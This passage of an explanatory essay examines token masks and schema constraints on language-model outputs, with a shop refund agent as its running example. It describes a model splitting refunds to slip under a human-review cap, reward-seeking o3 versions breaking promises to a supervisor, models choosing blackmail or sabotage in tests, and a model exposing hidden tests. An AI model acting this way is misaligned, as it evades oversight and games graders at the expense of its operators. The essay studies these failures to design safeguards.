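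Masking didn't help when the model left out part of the task. One prompt required a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without a mask, and the schema accepted a list with one call. Llama 3.2 1B wrote both calls under one of the two engines. The body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", but it got full marks because the scoring program checked only that the field was there.

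Larger models also produce valid output with wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models tested passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. When three of the models worked from audio sources, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 points. *ExtractBench* (2026) found a larger effect for GPT-5 on credit agreements, where the share of correct fields fell from 86.9% to 70.0% in the provider's structured-output mode. The paper suggests that following the grammar may compete with attention to the document. That is doubtful, because the engine, not the model, keeps track of the grammar. The structured mode also moved the schema out of the prompt, which may have changed how the model used it.

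### How a mask hides disagreement

Suppose a customer asks for a refund but the conversation doesn't make clear how much they paid. At the amount field, the model gives a probability of 0.90 to `"`, the start of the word "unknown" in quotation marks, 0.06 to `80` and 0.04 to `50`. The schema requires a number, so the mask removes the quotation mark and rescales the rest:

| Token | Without mask | With mask |
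|---|---|---|
| `"` (the start of "unknown") | 0.90 | 0 |
| `80` | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| `50` | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The shop's software receives an 80-dollar refund that looks the same as one the model produced with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that masking can't hurt accuracy doesn't apply if the correct answer is "unknown", because the schema excludes that answer. Similarly, a format with no place for a refusal can suppress one the model would otherwise have given.

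The obvious remedy is to add an escape option, such as a null value for the amount or an action that passes the request to an employee. This helps, but it doesn't fully restore the model's original choice. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested models that had to pick one of ten tools or answer "None" if no tool fitted, with a mask that allowed only those eleven answers. It used three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean, on 200 requests that needed a tool and 200 that didn't.

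On requests that needed no tool, the mask lowered accuracy compared with free text in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and didn't significantly raise it in the other two. On requests that did need a tool, it raised accuracy in all six. In a second comparison, the unmasked model also had to stop after one line, which separates the effect of the mask from that of the length limit. For the smallest model in English, the mask then lowered correct answers of "None" from 59.0% to 35.5% and raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0%.

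This can happen when a model has many ways to decline and the mask allows only one. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to "None", 0.5 to "I" (the start of "I don't think any of these tools fits") and 0.3 to the name of a weather tool. The total probability of declining is 0.7. Blocking "I" raises the weather tool to 0.6 and "None" to 0.4, so a system that takes the most likely token calls the weather tool.

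In 698 cases, the mask also turned a wrong answer into a correct decision to decline ("None"). In 545 of these, the model's one-line answer had been unreadable, so most of the gain came from repairing the format. Lee also cites a case in which a schema stopped open models from calling tools at all, because it didn't allow the bracket that begins a tool call.

Developers can detect some of these cases by logging how much probability the mask removes. In the refund example, the mask removes 0.90 of the probability at the amount field, and the shop could send every call above some threshold to an employee. In Lee's data, the removed probability strongly predicted harm to an answer when it was above about 0.48, but did not predict harm below that. The 0.48 figure is uncertain (the interval runs from 0.32 to 0.52) and comes from three small models of one family.

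A high value can also be harmless. If a model tends to put its JSON in a Markdown fence, the mask may remove 99% of the probability at the first token without affecting the refund. The log is therefore most useful for fields that carry a decision, such as the action and the amount. Even there, it misses confident mistakes, because the mask removes almost nothing when the model gives a probability of 0.99 to a wrong amount that the mask allows.

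To catch those mistakes, the shop needs a content check that doesn't rely on the model's probabilities. Its software can compare the refund with the price on the order, just as a calendar program could compare the duration with the number in the request. Ray recommends reporting the rate of valid but wrong outputs separately and constraining the output as late as possible. In a small test with four models, letting the model solve the problem first and then putting the answer in the required format gave 40.7% correct outputs, compared with 26.8% for a schema with only an answer field. Both methods produced valid output at least 99% of the time.

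### Limits on each call and limits on the total

All these remedies concern a single output. The model's aim, the second sense of intent, matters when it writes many.

A mask doesn't change a model's weights, so whatever tendency made the model favor a forbidden output remains and can lead to another output that the mask allows. GPT-2 still wrote toxic text when a mask blocked a list of toxic words.

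Suppose training has rewarded the customer-service model for satisfied customers, and a customer is owed 250 dollars. The shop caps the model's refunds at 100 dollars so that an employee reviews larger ones. The mask blocks 250, so the model refunds 100. When the customer asks for the other 150, the model issues another refund of 100 and one of 50. Every call is valid and the customer is satisfied, but no employee has reviewed the case. A persistent customer who is owed nothing could get ten refunds of 100 dollars in the same way.

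The model needs no intention to evade the cap for this to happen. The constraint tests one call at a time, while the purpose of the cap concerns the total. If a₁, a₂, … aₙ are the refunds on one order, the two conditions are:

per call: aₖ ≤ 100 for every k

in total: a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ 100

A test that checks each call in isolation can guarantee the second condition for n calls only if it caps each call at 100/n dollars. For ten calls, the cap is 10 dollars, which would block most of the refunds the shop wants to allow. If the number of calls is unlimited, no cap above zero can guarantee the condition.

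The constraint therefore has to depend on earlier calls. After a refund of 80 dollars on order 4417, the shop's software can build the next mask to allow only amounts up to 20 dollars. This works as long as the record is current. If two conversations about the same order run at once, the software may read a balance of 100 dollars in both and refund 100 dollars twice, so the payment system has to check and update the balance in a single step.

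Even if the total is calculated correctly, the constraint limits only what the total includes. With a per-order limit, a customer with twelve orders can still receive the maximum refund twelve times, and a limit on refunds doesn't cover discount codes or free replacements. A model that tends to satisfy customers may use any of these gaps if it has the tools. Someone at the shop has to notice each gap and write another constraint to close it.

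### Satisfying a formula with the wrong concepts

A training penalty does change the weights, so it could in principle also change the model's aim, but research on image classifiers gives a reason to doubt that it does. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, study networks that recognize concepts in an image and use a logical formula to connect them to a decision. They call it a reasoning shortcut when such a network fits its training data as well as possible but has learned concepts that don't mean what their names suggest.

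In their main example, a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data are labelled only with whether the car should stop. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light still stops in all the right cases and satisfies the formula, so its training loss is as low as that of a network with the right concepts. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the formula requires stopping for either one. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance then drives toward pedestrians, and this decision still satisfies the new rule when the rule is applied to the network's labels.

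The shortcuts can be counted in small cases. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits but learns only from their sums. The training set has two pairs, 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. If the network reads each image separately, it can assign any two digits that add up to 9 to the first pair (10 ways) and any two that add up to 5 to the second (6 ways). Of these 60 combinations, the 59 that misread any of the digits are shortcuts.

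Extra training tasks can rule most of them out. If the network also has to predict the products, 20 and 6, each pair has to contain the right two digits, and only their order remains open, which leaves four combinations. Labeling the concepts directly removes the ambiguity, but people have to provide the labels. According to the 2025 overview, methods that need no labels are less reliable, and networks usually assign high confidence even to concepts they have learned wrongly.

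Semantic loss and methods that enforce the formula at prediction time are both open to these shortcuts, because the ambiguity comes from the formula and the data. Implications such as the shop's ¬R ∨ G make shortcuts easy. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy "if P, then Q" by always denying P, without ever learning what Q means.

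A model can also learn a less obvious shortcut. Suppose that in all the training conversations, the customers who said they had returned their goods really had. The data then fits both "the goods came back" and "the customer says the goods came back". A model that has learned the second concept has a low loss and passes every test from the same source, but it fails when a customer lies about a return.

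The theory of reasoning shortcuts assumes a separate layer of concepts and a fixed formula, so whether language models have such shortcuts in the strict sense is an open question, according to the 2025 overview. Pretraining may also teach a language model what "returned" means before any penalty applies, but that doesn't ensure that the model uses this meaning when it fills in the field.

### What models learn from examples and rewards

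Experiments on language models in 2026 show more directly how far trained behavior carries over to new situations. None of them used semantic loss, so their evidence about training with logical constraints is indirect.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, used tests in which a model can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant had behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

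Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits that covered other kinds of misbehavior. A very different training set contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original test as with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better on the broader audit.

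A logical penalty resembles the first, weaker kind of training. It marks outputs as acceptable or unacceptable without giving reasons, so a low violation rate on refund calls may be weak evidence of how the model will handle discount codes. Kutasov and colleagues describe their results as "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

The other experiment concerns the grader, the program that scores a model's outputs during training. A model that follows its developers' intentions behaves the same as one that does whatever it believes the grader rewards, as long as the model believes the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. To measure it, they trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described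 a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

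| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the models OpenAI releases. The method may also have side effects, because the documents made honesty a more prominent topic regardless of which preference they described.

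A constraint checker that gives rewards during training is a grader too, like the type checker that Biagiola and colleagues used. In the shop's case, a model that follows the refund rule and one that only satisfies the checker would get the same reward on every training example. Højmark and colleagues note that the usual remedy, more varied training data, may fail here, because a model that predicts the grader correctly also does well on the new data. The two models would behave differently only where the checker is absent or wrong.

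### The case for enforcement

The same findings support using token masks. If a developer can't tell from a model's behavior which aim it has learned, a safeguard that works for any aim is very useful. The guarantee holds for a model that has learned the wrong concept of "returned", for one that seeks reward, and for one that a customer has talked into trying to break the rule. It also holds after the shop replaces the model with a new version, whereas evidence about a trained tendency has to be collected again.

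A person can also read and completely test an automaton with six states, which nobody can do with the weights of a language model. Businesses already rely on similar constraints when they set a spending limit on an employee's company card, which works whether or not they know the cardholder's motives.

Research on shortcuts partly supports this view. Marconato and colleagues stress in their 2025 overview that shortcuts don't affect validity in systems that enforce the formula at prediction time. A developer who needs only valid and accurate decisions in situations the training data cover can ignore shortcuts. The ambulance example shows the limit of this argument, because there the formula takes its facts from the network. A constraint that depends on "returned" is independent of the model only if that fact comes from the warehouse.

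The argument is weaker when the model is good at finding gaps. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. A shop's model with that tendency and enough tools could find the uncounted discount codes before the shop does. Enforcement is therefore most reliable when the model has few tools and every use of them passes through a point that the shop controls.

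A shop's payment system can cap each refund call at 100 dollars, but with 10,000 refund requests a day and one refund for each, the shop could still lose a million dollars a day. If the payment system also stops automatic refunds once the day's total reaches 20,000 dollars, the shop can't lose more than that through refunds, whatever the model writes. Which customers get the 20,000 dollars still depends on how the model was trained.
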